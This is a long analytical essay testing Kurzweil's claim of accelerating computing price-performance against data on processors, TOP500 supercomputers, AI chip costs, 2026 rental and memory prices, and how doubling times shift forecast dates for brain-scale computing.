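Nagy and colleagues object that separate regimes make a poor theory. If the theory allows two trends, a third could start tomorrow, so past trends can't be used to forecast. They also repeat a warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson that people can tell almost any story by choosing where to divide the record. They therefore had a computer choose the breaks, and they declined to interpret the results as technological revolutions. Kurzweil's curve has the advantage of giving a definite prediction.

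The break in Nordhaus's data in the 1940s coincides with the arrival of electronic computers, a possible cause that is known independently of the data. The decades after it are hard to reconcile with smooth acceleration, because the doubling time rose from 1.5 years to 3.2 before falling to 0.9. If we leave out the poorly measured prewar machines, the only evidence in his data that growth in computing per dollar speeds up over time is a single change around 1985.

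The timing of these changes does not fit well with one reply Kurzweil could make, that each paradigm brings its own bursts and pauses and his curve describes their average. Computer makers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits during the forty years when the doubling time was getting longer. The acceleration of the 1980s came in the middle of the integrated-circuit paradigm, and Nordhaus remarks that the industry was then relying on "a largely unchanged core architecture".

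The change in 1985 also shows how badly extrapolation can fail. On Nordhaus's figures, computing per dollar grew about 1.4 million-fold from 1985 to 2006. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the average pace since 1945, a doubling every 23 months, would have predicted growth of about 2,000-fold. One who extended the pace of the previous decade would have predicted about 90-fold. Someone who extended the 1985–2006 pace could overestimate later growth just as badly.

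Nordhaus wrote that the history of computing up to 2006 showed no slackening of innovation, and that computers were approaching the capacity of the human brain. But his data give no reason to expect the next change of pace to be an acceleration. The doubling time should have shrunk to about eleven months by 2020 if Kurzweil's curve is right, but it could just as well have gone back to two years or more if the century consists of separate periods with different rates of improvement.

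## Did processors and supercomputers keep the pace after 2005?

On most measures of general-purpose computing, the doubling time went back to two years or more. Improvement in individual processors slowed first, because engineers could no longer raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. Supercomputers kept improving at their old pace for some years more, partly by using more electricity, and then slowed too.

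### The end of Dennard scaling

A transistor uses energy each time it switches. Its power consumption is roughly

P = fCV²,

where f is the number of switches per second, V is the voltage, and C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge each switch has to move. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard worked out what happens if a transistor's dimensions and its voltage shrink together. Suppose both shrink to 0.7 of their old values. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, C also falls to 0.7, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor uses 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.5 times as much power as before, so the whole chip uses no more than the old one.

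This rule, called Dennard scaling, failed around 2006 because the supply voltage stopped falling. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) names two causes that Dennard had overlooked: the threshold voltage, at which a transistor switches on, and the leakage current, which flows even when the transistor is off. Neither shrinks in proportion to the transistor. Lowering the threshold voltage increases leakage, but unless it is lowered, the supply voltage can't fall much further.

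The table shows what one new generation of chips gains with and without a drop in voltage. When the voltage doesn't drop, designers also keep the clock speed constant, because raising it would double the chip's power consumption.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls | Voltage and clock stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in the same area | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Clock frequency | 1.4-fold | none |
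| Power used by the chip | none | 1.4-fold |
| Calculations per second, at best | 2.8-fold | 2-fold |
| Calculations per unit of energy | 2.8-fold | 1.4-fold |

Actual chips did slightly worse. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC said performance per watt rose 2.8-fold per generation while voltages were falling and about 1.3-fold per generation afterwards. If a generation takes two years, performance per watt went from doubling every 16 months to taking more than five years to double.

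House's eighteen-month doubling and Kurzweil's twelve-month doubling both depended on faster clocks. With a constant clock, only the two-year doubling of components remains. The Next Platform (2019) reported that processors rarely ran much above 3.5 GHz and that 5 GHz was close to the limit. The fastest supercomputer of 2026 runs at 1.55 GHz, about the speed of Intel's Pentium 4 when it went on sale in 2000. If clocks had kept speeding up from 3.5 GHz in 2005, they would have reached about 40 GHz by 2026 at House's rate of about 12% a year, or about 5,000 GHz at Kurzweil's 41%.

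### More cores instead of faster ones

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Doubling the clock frequency speeds up nearly any program, but doubling the number of cores helps only with work that the program can divide among them. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, n cores speed it up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

Under Amdahl's law, if 10% of a program's single-core running time goes to work that can't be split among cores, four cores make the program 3.1 times as fast, 64 cores make it 8.8 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

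Another way of speeding up processors was also reaching its limit. Since the 1980s, designers had made each core work on more instructions at once. To do this, the core has to guess which way the program will go at each branch, and a wrong guess wastes the work done since. A modern core may have 60 instructions in progress, including about 15 branches. To have a 90% chance of getting all 15 right, it must predict each one correctly 99.3% of the time, which few general-purpose programs allow. Growth would therefore probably have slowed even if the voltage had kept falling.

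The computer scientist John Hennessy (2020) illustrated the result with a chart from the textbook he wrote with David Patterson. The chart shows the best score each year on SPECint, a standard set of test programs.

| Years | Growth in single-processor performance per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 20 months |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6 years |
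| 2015–2018 | 3.5% | 20 years |

From 2003 to 2018, performance grew about ninefold. At the earlier rate, it would have grown more than 500-fold. Even in its best period, performance took slightly more than eighteen months to double.

This is the clearest slowdown in any record of computing, but it does not directly test Kurzweil's claim. A program that simulates a brain could probably divide its work among many cores, because a brain's neurons all work at the same time. The relevant measure for such a program is how much computing a dollar buys across all the cores.

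### What a dollar bought

By that measure the slowdown came later. AI Impacts estimated that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years in the quarter century to 2015, or doubled every 14 or 15 months. One series behind this estimate, Rieber and Muehlhauser's extension of Koh and Magee's data, grew about 3,200-fold from 2000 to 2014. Kurzweil's curve gives 6,500-fold for the same years, so this series was only one doubling behind. However, the series drops sharply in its last few years.

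AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* gives a much slower rate for about 2011 to 2017, tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every three to five years. At that rate, computing per dollar would have grown 2.4-fold to 4-fold over those six years. Kurzweil's curve rises 60-fold over the same period, which is 15 to 25 times as much.

This estimate is shaky. Grace (2017), who worked on it, explained that errors in computer price data hardly matter in a chart covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, but can hide all the progress of a few years. The two best sources were the theoretical speeds of graphics chips, taken from Wikipedia, and a collection of scores on a commercial benchmark called Passmark. Both showed prices falling much more slowly than before. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* later used a larger dataset and found that graphics chips' performance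 per dollar doubled every two and a half years. The slowdown was probably milder than AI Impacts thought, but this is still much slower than Kurzweil's doubling every year.

The largest chips have kept to Moore's two-year rule, as Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* also finds, but by 2018 Intel's processors had only about a fifteenth as many transistors as the rule predicted. If they fell behind gradually from 2000, their transistor count doubled about every three and a half years. Hennessy's slides also show the cost per transistor falling more slowly.

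Kurzweil's measure depends on what the buyer pays, so a rise in chip prices offsets some of the gain from a rising transistor count. Del Sozzo and Fleming (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the release prices of Nvidia's data centre chips doubled about every five years. If the number of transistors on such a chip doubles every two years, the number per dollar doubles only every 3.3 years (1/2 − 1/5 = 1/3.3). Release prices include Nvidia's profit, so the manufacturing cost per transistor may have fallen faster than the price.

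### Supercomputers

The best continuous record of supercomputer speed is TOP500, a list, published twice a year since 1993, of the 500 fastest machines. It ranks them by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which is precise to about sixteen decimal digits. One exaflop/s is 10^18 of these arithmetic operations per second.

The 500 machines on the first TOP500 list had a combined speed of 1.17 trillion operations per second (TOP500, 2018). The list's combined speed was 0.25 exaflop/s, or 250,000 trillion operations per second, by November 2013 (eWeek, *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer*) and 2.43 exaflop/s by November 2020 (TOP500, 2020). It reached 19.57 exaflop/s in November 2026, according to a Chinese news report, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026).

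| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 machines combined | 1993–2013 | 14 months |
| All 500 machines combined | 2013–2020 | 26 months |
| All 500 machines combined | 2020–2026 | 24 months |
| Slowest machine on the list | 1994–2008 | 13 months |
| Slowest machine on the list | about 2009–2014 | 19 months |
| Slowest machine on the list | 2020–2026 | 5.4 years |

For twenty years the combined speed doubled nearly as fast as Kurzweil's yearly rule requires, but since 2013 it has followed Moore's two-year rule. The slowest machine's speed began growing more slowly five years earlier, in June 2008. Erich Strohmaier, who helps compile the list, attributes both slowdowns to the end of Dennard scaling, and the gap between them to differences in how customers buy. According to The Next Platform's account of his explanation, the machines near the bottom belong mostly to companies,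 which delayed purchases or bought smaller machines when new ones offered less for the money. National laboratories have steady budgets, so they saved for an extra year or two and bought larger machines. Those machines account for most of the combined speed, so the slowdown stayed hidden until the laboratories could no longer lengthen the time between purchases.

Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, notes that the combined performance of the TOP500 supercomputers used to outpace Moore's law because buyers kept putting more chips into each machine. Growth in the total therefore reflects larger budgets as well as better chips. Electricity limits how many chips buyers can add. A laboratory that already uses all the power its building can supply must put up a new one or wait for more efficient chips.

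Records of power consumption let us roughly separate the two causes. *KHARMA* (2024), which describes software for astrophysical simulations, fits growth rates to the average machine on the list. Before 2013, its peak speed grew as 2^(0.88t), with t in years, and from 2008 to 2013 its power consumption grew as 2^(0.56t). Subtracting the exponents leaves 2^(0.32t) for speed per watt, a doubling every 3.1 years. After 2013, speed grew as 2^(0.49t) and power as 2^(0.14t), which leaves 2^(0.35t), a doubling every 2.9 years. Efficiency therefore improved at almost the same rate before and after 2013, while power consumption grew much more slowly afterwards. The calculation is approximate because not every owner reports power use and the first speed figure also covers years before 2008. But it suggests that improvement in chips had already slowed by 2008, and that the yearly doubling in the last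 few years before 2013 depended on a growth in electricity use that could not continue.

If speed per watt keeps doubling every three years or so, supercomputers could return to doubling in speed every year only if their power consumption doubled about every eighteen months. LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the list since June 2026, uses 42 megawatts. After ten years of such growth, its successor would need over 4,000 megawatts, the output of several large power stations.

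Results for a single half-year can mislead. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the total rose by 25% in the six months to June 2026, but LineShine alone accounted for more than half of the increase. In the next six months the total rose by 4.4%. The November list had only 27 new machines, the fewest ever, and its top ten did not change.

The list also misses much of the growth in computing. Submission is voluntary (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, 2025), and the organisers have remarked that new hardware increasingly goes into AI clusters. The leading AI supercomputers doubled their speed every nine months from 2019 to 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That figure is based on theoretical speed at lower precision, and part of the growth came from higher spending, so neither series can show how fast computing gets cheaper.

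### Computations per unit of energy

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that the number of computations a computer performs per joule doubled about every eighteen months. This trend matters for Kurzweil's forecast because electricity is part of the cost of computing, although his measure leaves it out.

Supercomputers have not kept to Koomey's rate. Benhari and colleagues report that the efficiency record rose from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, doubling about every two and a half years. They found that progress came closest to Koomey's rate for a few years after 2019, when machines with graphics chips moved up the rankings, and then nearly stopped. In June 2026 the record was 73 billion, only 12% higher than in 2023. From late 2013 to June 2026 the record rose 16-fold, whereas doubling every eighteen months would have raised it more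 than 300-fold.

*Modeling the Carbon Footprint of HPC* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about computing per tonne of carbon dioxide. It projects that this figure will rise by a fixed amount each year, so each doubling will take longer than the last. But the figure also depends on how power stations generate electricity, which makes it a less direct measure of chips.

### Has a new paradigm taken over?

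In Kurzweil's theory, the end of rising clock speeds would be one paradigm levelling off before the next takes over. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* uses this argument to defend his curve. Its author had seen careful analyses that put the doubling time at two to three years, but considers them poor guides to the future because an updated chart shows Kurzweil's trend continuing through 2023. The recent points on that chart are graphics chips, which do thousands of simple calculations at once.

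Graphics chips fit part of Kurzweil's pattern well. Like transistors in portable radios, they sold well in a niche, video games, before they took over other work. But they are still integrated circuits, made in the same factories as ordinary processors and subject to the same voltage limits. In 2001 Kurzweil named three-dimensional circuits as the successor. Modern AI chips use stacks of memory chips, so that forecast has partly come true, though most of the calculating still happens in a flat layer of silicon.

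If any fast-improving chip can be called a new paradigm after the fact, no slowdown could count against the theory. A fair test should compare the price of the same kind of calculation before and after the change of paradigm. By that test, graphics chips have done little for 64-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and Fleming found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the type of operation. Prices also rose, so 64-bit speed per dollar doubled every 3.5 years at best. The chips' 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years.

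Lower precision is a real gain when a task doesn't need all the digits, and simulating a brain may not need them. TOP500 runs a second test in which machines do most of the work at low precision and then correct the answer to full accuracy. El Capitan, an American machine, is 9.6 times as fast on this test as on the ordinary one. For a Japanese machine with recent Nvidia chips, the ratio is 24. But designers can't keep halving the precision, because four halvings take it from 64 bits to 4, which leaves very little to cut.

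Specialised chips have also improved without Dennard scaling. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that Google's AI supercomputers became about 3,600 times as fast from 2017 to 2025. Larger machines account for a factor of about 40 and faster chips for most of the rest, including a factor of two from a switch to 8-bit arithmetic. At constant precision, the speed of each chip rose 50-fold, doubling every 17 months. This is good evidence that chip design can make up for much of the loss of Dennard scaling, but weaker evidence about price, because the comparison leaves out what the chips cost.

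In 2019 The Next Platform doubted that such gains could last, arguing that moving to graphics chips helps only once, because their clock speeds aren't rising either. *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*, which it published later that year, predicted that the coming exaflop machines would bring only a short-lived surge. The TOP500 record so far fits that prediction. The list's combined speed has grown about twelvefold since 2019, again doubling every two years, even though more than half of the machines now use graphics chips or other accelerators.

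For Kurzweil's dates to hold, a new paradigm would have to make computing grow faster than the old rate. Computing that fell behind his curve by a factor of 15 to 25 in the 2010s and then resumed growing at the curve's pace would stay behind by that factor and reach each of his milestones about four years late. For computing to catch up, its price per calculation would have to halve in well under a year for several years running. Even by Kurzweil's own figures, that price halved every sixteen months on average from 2005 to 2023.

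## How fast do AI chips improve per dollar?

AI chip performance per dollar doubled about every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025. Studies of longer periods mostly find a doubling every two to two and a half years. The shortest doubling time cited, about one year, is known as Huang's law, and much of that improvement comes from measuring later chips on easier calculations than earlier chips. In 2026 a shortage of chips and memory made computing more expensive for many customers.

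### Many simple calculations at once

An ordinary processor has a few complex cores, each working through its own list of instructions. A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of simple cores, and groups of them carry out the same instruction on different data. This suits video games, which apply one rule to millions of pixels, and AI, because running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples of AI accelerators, chips that specialise in this work.

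In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, units that only multiply and add matrices. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. A first-generation tensor core multiplied two four-by-four matrices in one tick. Each of the 16 entries in the result is the sum of four products, so the core did 64 multiplications per tick without a faster clock.

Chips also gain speed by working with shorter numbers. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. Halving the length usually doubles the operations per second. Neural networks tolerate the lost precision well, though developers often train a model with longer numbers than they use to run it.

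### One chip, four speeds

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, shows how much the number format matters. The speeds below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), and the last column divides them by $26,000, Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's price in 2025.

| Format | Operations per second | Operations × bits, per second | Operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
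| 32-bit, ordinary cores | about 66 trillion | 2,100 trillion | 2.5 billion |
| 32-bit, tensor cores | 495 trillion | 15,840 trillion | 19 billion |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 990 trillion | 15,840 trillion | 38 billion |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,980 trillion | 15,840 trillion | 76 billion |

The same chip at the same price is 30 times as fast in the last row as in the first. Someone making a chart could mistakenly count that difference, nearly five doublings, as progress. If 32-bit speed per dollar really doubles every 2.1 years, a chart that starts with one chip's ordinary 32-bit speed and ends ten years later with another's 8-bit speed would show a doubling every year.

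Multiplying each speed by the number of bits, as in the third column, removes most of this distortion. The H100 then gets the same score in all three tensor formats, so a maker can't raise a chip's score just by halving the length of its numbers. Tensor cores still raise the score, though part of that gain comes from lower precision, because Nvidia's TF32 tensor format uses only 19 of its 32 bits.

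### The chips people bought from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI used this bit-adjusted measure for its 2026 estimate. For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the performance of all the chips sold and divided it by what buyers paid:

performance per dollar = Σ(sᵢnᵢ) / Σ(pᵢnᵢ),

where sᵢ is the bit-adjusted speed of chip i, pᵢ its price and nᵢ the number sold. The result is an average weighted by spending. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, buyers spent $15.5 billion on Nvidia's GB200, which gave 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and $32 billion on its GB300, which gave 2.33 times as much. The average for these two chips is 2.14. Including all the other chips raises it to about 2.3.

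The data cover 24 chips over twelve quarters. The 49% annual growth rate is adjusted for inflation, and its 90% interval is 36 to 66%, which corresponds to doubling times of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The interval is wide because growth was uneven. Until mid-2024, most spending went to the H100, whose price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Then buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

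The estimate also depends on how the analyst draws the trend line. Performance per dollar rose from 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 trillion in the last quarter of 2025. Those two points alone give a doubling time of 2.1 years. The fitted line is steeper because the average stayed low for a long time before it rose.

Performance per dollar grows quickly when a new generation of chips arrives, but this burst ends once most buyers have switched. Blackwell chips accounted for 20% of spending in late 2024 and 79% a year later. The burst may already have been ending by then, since Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that performance per dollar rose by only 2 or 3% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. An average over several generations is more reliable. Epoch AI's comparison of the GB300 with the P100, an Nvidia chip from 2016, provides a rough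 check. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much after inflation and is roughly 200 times as fast, so it gives about 37 times the performance per dollar, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years.

However, both results depend on 4-bit arithmetic. On the GB300's family of chips, switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers triples the speed instead of doubling it, so the bit adjustment doesn't cancel the gain. Epoch AI's figures for the GB300 make sense only if they use its 4-bit speed. With its 8-bit speed, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 would be about 40% a year, a doubling every 2.1 years. Customers who can use 4-bit numbers get the faster rate, but many tasks need more precision.

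Epoch AI also had to estimate most of the prices, because Nvidia's large customers negotiate in private and Google and Amazon make chips mainly for their own use. For Google's and Amazon's chips, it used what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which leaves out the profit that a chip designer like Nvidia adds. This makes Google's chips look cheap. Its TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but an outside buyer would probably have to pay more for it.

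The prices cover only the chip and its card or module. Epoch AI notes that servers, networks and buildings add substantially to the cost. Electricity adds less. A chip of the GB300's generation draws about 1,100 watts, so running it continuously for four years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,100, while the chip itself sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

Finally, the estimate uses peak speeds, but AI training typically runs at 20 to 70% of peak. Real performance can also grow faster than peak performance when software improves or chips exchange data more quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

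### Nvidia's chips since 2007

Del Sozzo and Fleming collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential to each characteristic, once using all the chips and once using only the best-performing chip from each year. The table gives the doubling times in years.

| Quantity | All chips | Best chip of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.4 | 1.3 |
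| 32-bit speed | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Memory capacity | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Price at release | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Power consumption | 15 | 8.5 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The best chips gain speed faster than the whole range of chips, but their speed per dollar grows slightly more slowly because their prices also rise faster. For the whole range, 32-bit speed per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. These figures use prices that aren't adjusted for inflation. American inflation averaged about 2.5% a year over the period, so the inflation-adjusted doubling time for 16-bit speed per dollar is about 1.9 years.

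Part of the growth in 16-bit speed can't happen again. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and Fleming used the older chips' 32-bit speeds instead. The new circuits and the tensor cores that followed made the chips roughly ten times as fast. Without that jump, the doubling time per dollar over the eighteen-year record would be about three years instead of two. The jump was a real improvement for matrix multiplication, but a forecaster who extends the two-year trend assumes that designers will keep finding others like it. Del Sozzo and Fleming doubt that the trend will continue, because they expect diminishing returns from shorter numbers and from joining several pieces of silicon into one chip.

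Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Bandwidth per dollar, where bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, doubles only about every nine years. An H100 can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but fetch only 3.3 trillion bytes, or 1.65 trillion 16-bit numbers. To run at full speed, it has to do 600 operations with each number it fetches. A program that did only one multiplication and one addition with each number would reach a third of one percent of the peak. AI developers avoid this by processing many inputs together, so that the chip fetches each number once and uses it for all of them. This might not be possible in a simulation of a single brain. If the chip had to fetch the strength of every connection for each calculation, the nine-year doubling time would be more relevant than the two-year one.

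### Why earlier estimates were slower

Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 GPUs found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. It counted only 32-bit operations on ordinary cores, which left out tensor cores. In 2023 Epoch AI used the same kind of measure for chips that developers had used for AI and found a doubling time of 2.1 years, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.9. The economist Martin Baily and colleagues, whose work Del Sozzo and Fleming discuss, also left out tensor cores. They found that the price of a calculation fell by about 24% a year, halving about every two and a half years.

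The 2022 study concluded that a doubling time below two years was implausible. Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.7 years does not contradict this, because it includes the large gains from tensor cores that the older measure missed. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that GPUs' raw speed grew only about 20% a year, doubling every 3.8 years, and that tensor cores and lower-precision number formats provided the rest of the improvement.

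The measured rate also depends on which chips are counted. In the 2022 data, speed per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for the 26 GPUs used in AI research, but every three years for the GPUs that offered the best value each month. Epoch AI suspected that the AI figure was fast partly because laboratories had started to buy better GPUs, which is a change in purchasing rather than in technology. This can also affect the 2026 estimate, because a spending-weighted average rises when buyers move to better-value chips that were already on sale.

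Epoch AI's earlier studies measured ordinary cores and tensor cores separately, whereas Del Sozzo and Fleming switch from one to the other as soon as tensor cores appear, because both take up the same limited space on the chip. They find that 16-bit speed per dollar grows 41% a year, compared with Epoch AI's 30%. For 32-bit speed per dollar, they get 31%, almost the same as Epoch AI's 30%. The combined trend is better for working out how much a buyer has gained, but separate trends are better for judging whether the gains will continue, because they don't mix steady improvement with a single large jump.

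### What Huang's law counts

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, which is a doubling every 1.1 years. At a trade show in 2024, he presented a thousandfold improvement in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years. He compared the P100 of 2016, which performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, which performs 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second.

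Two of those ten doublings come from cutting the numbers from 16 bits to 4. A third comes from sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip zeros. If at least two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero, the chip can finish in half the time, so Nvidia doubles the speed it states. Without these three doublings, speed still doubled every 1.14 years.

Huang's law also ignores price. The price of Nvidia's best chips doubled about every 3.4 years, and subtracting that growth gives

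1/T(speed per dollar) = 1/1.14 − 1/3.4 = 1/1.7.

After adjusting for changes in counting and including the price, the most optimistic claim about GPUs gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

Del Sozzo and Fleming criticise Huang's comparison because it uses only five chips or chip families and mixes number formats. Huang could reply that many customers run their models with 4-bit numbers and so benefit from the full speed. That is a fair defence of the past figure, but it doesn't support a forecast, because 4-bit numbers have few bits left to remove.

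### Prices in 2026

Epoch AI's price-performance data end in 2025 and list one price for nearly every chip, no matter how long it stays on sale. They therefore can't show how prices changed in 2026, when demand for AI outgrew the supply of chips. Rental prices are the clearest evidence, because an H100's performance stays the same when its rent changes.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar therefore rented 28% less computing than five months before, whereas at Epoch AI's average growth rate it would have rented 18% more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 companies in this market, found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. The firm has some interest in the market because it helps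 AI laboratories find chips to rent, but other records also show rising prices.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. The consultancy IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's price for reserved H100s rose 15% between August and October, from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour. These prices cover different kinds of contract, so they can't be joined into one series.

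Newer chips did not clearly give renters more computing per dollar. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the B300 rented for about $10.85 an hour in late November. That is four times the H100's October rent, for at most 3.5 times the bit-adjusted speed. The comparison is weak because the two rents were probably calculated differently, but it suggests that the owners of new chips were keeping much of the gain from faster hardware.

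The median advertised rent for the oldest group of GPUs fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. For the newest group it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, partly because more expensive models joined the listings.

The purchase price of an H100 didn't fall either. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, listed cards at $25,000 to $35,000 in July. The lower end is close to Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, even though the H100 was four years old by July.

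Memory prices rose far more. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main working memory of computers, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%. The average price per unit therefore rose about 4.5-fold. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports a forecast that prices, including those of the fast memory that AI chips use, will rise another 15 to 20% in the fourth quarter.

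If memory accounts for 20% of the cost of a server and memory prices rise 4.5-fold, the server costs 1.7 times as much, which cancels about 16 months of progress at Epoch AI's average rate. The actual effect could be smaller, because many buyers have long-term contracts that cap their prices. It could also be larger, because SemiAnalysis found that makers of AI servers raised their prices by much more than their component costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or cancelled new installations, which worsened the shortage of rented chips.

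Spending on memory also leaves less money for processors. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory accounts for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will account for 68% in 2027, when their total capital spending is forecast to grow by 50%. If both forecasts are right, their spending on everything other than memory will fall by about 9%.

None of this shows that the technology stopped improving. Memory makers have gone through booms and slumps, including the slump Moore described in 1997, and a future glut could reverse the price increases. But a quick reversal did not look likely in November 2026. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts that prices will keep rising in both halves of 2027, but more slowly.

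### One year, eighteen months or two years?

Each of the doubling times in the dispute over Kurzweil's law is correct for some measure of AI chips.

| Doubling time | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 years | Huang's law: speed of the best chips, whatever their price or number format |
| About 1 year | Bit-adjusted speed per dollar, but only during the switch to Blackwell chips |
| 1.4 years | 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips, ignoring price |
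| 1.7 years | Bit-adjusted speed per dollar, 2023–2025 |
| 2.0 years | 16-bit speed per dollar, 2007–2025 |
| 2.1 to 2.5 years | 32-bit speed per dollar in several studies |
| 8 to 9 years | Memory capacity and bandwidth per dollar |

The evidence suggests that speed per dollar, Kurzweil's measure, doubles about every two years if the number format stays the same. The margin of error of Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025 includes doubling every eighteen months, but not every year.

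Kurzweil's figure for 2005 to 2023, a doubling every sixteen months, is faster than any of the multi-year rates per dollar in the table. Number formats may explain the difference. He credits a Google computer with 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, which is more than an H100 achieves even with 8-bit numbers, so he is almost certainly counting low-precision operations. The older machines on his chart had no tensor cores and mostly used longer numbers. If tensor cores and shorter numbers made computing 30 times as fast, as they do on the H100, they account for nearly five of his 13.5 doublings since 2005, and the remaining doublings took about 2.1 years each.

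## How far does the doubling period move the predicted date?

Counting from 2000, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain in 2022 if capacity doubled every year, or in 2033 if it doubled every eighteen months. It would buy the capacity of all human brains in 2055 at the faster rate and 2083 at the slower one. Kurzweil assumes that doubling keeps getting faster, and his own dates are 2023 and 2049. The first has passed, but at the end of 2025, $1,000 bought only about a hundredth of the computing that he thinks a brain does. Counting from that level instead puts the first date in the 2030s or early 2040s and the second between 2066 and 2118.

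### Counting the doublings

The wait until computing reaches a target is

years to wait = T × log₂(target / present level),

where T is the doubling time in years and the logarithm counts the doublings still needed. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 bought 10^9.4 calculations per second in 2000. His target for one brain, 10^16, is 6.6 orders of magnitude higher. Each order of magnitude takes 3.32 doublings, so computing needed 21.9 doublings to get there. It needed 55.1 to reach 10^26, his figure for all human brains.

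| Doubling time after 2000 | One brain (10^16) | All human brains (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2022 | 2055 |
| 16 months | 2029 | 2074 |
| 18 months | 2033 | 2083 |
| 24 months | 2044 | 2110 |
| Shrinking, as on Kurzweil's curve | 2023 | 2049 |

Only the bottom row contains dates that Kurzweil published. The other dates come from putting his starting level and targets into the formula. Every month added to the doubling time delays the date for one brain by 21.9 months, because computing power has to double 21.9 times to reach that level. It delays the date for all brains by 55.1 months, or more than four and a half years.

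Other forecasters have used the same arithmetic. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, calculated that a top-end PC needed another five orders of magnitude of computing power to simulate a brain. It assumed growth of 2.5 orders of magnitude per decade, so it expected PCs to reach that level in 20 years, in the late 2020s. The institute called this rate Moore's law, but the rate is equivalent to doubling every fourteen and a half months. If computing power doubled every eighteen months instead, the wait would have been 25 years.

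The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s. Grace (2015) reports that by 2009 he thought it would take another 20 to 30 years, apparently because computing costs had fallen more slowly since 1990.

### Why shrinking doubling times matter most for the later date

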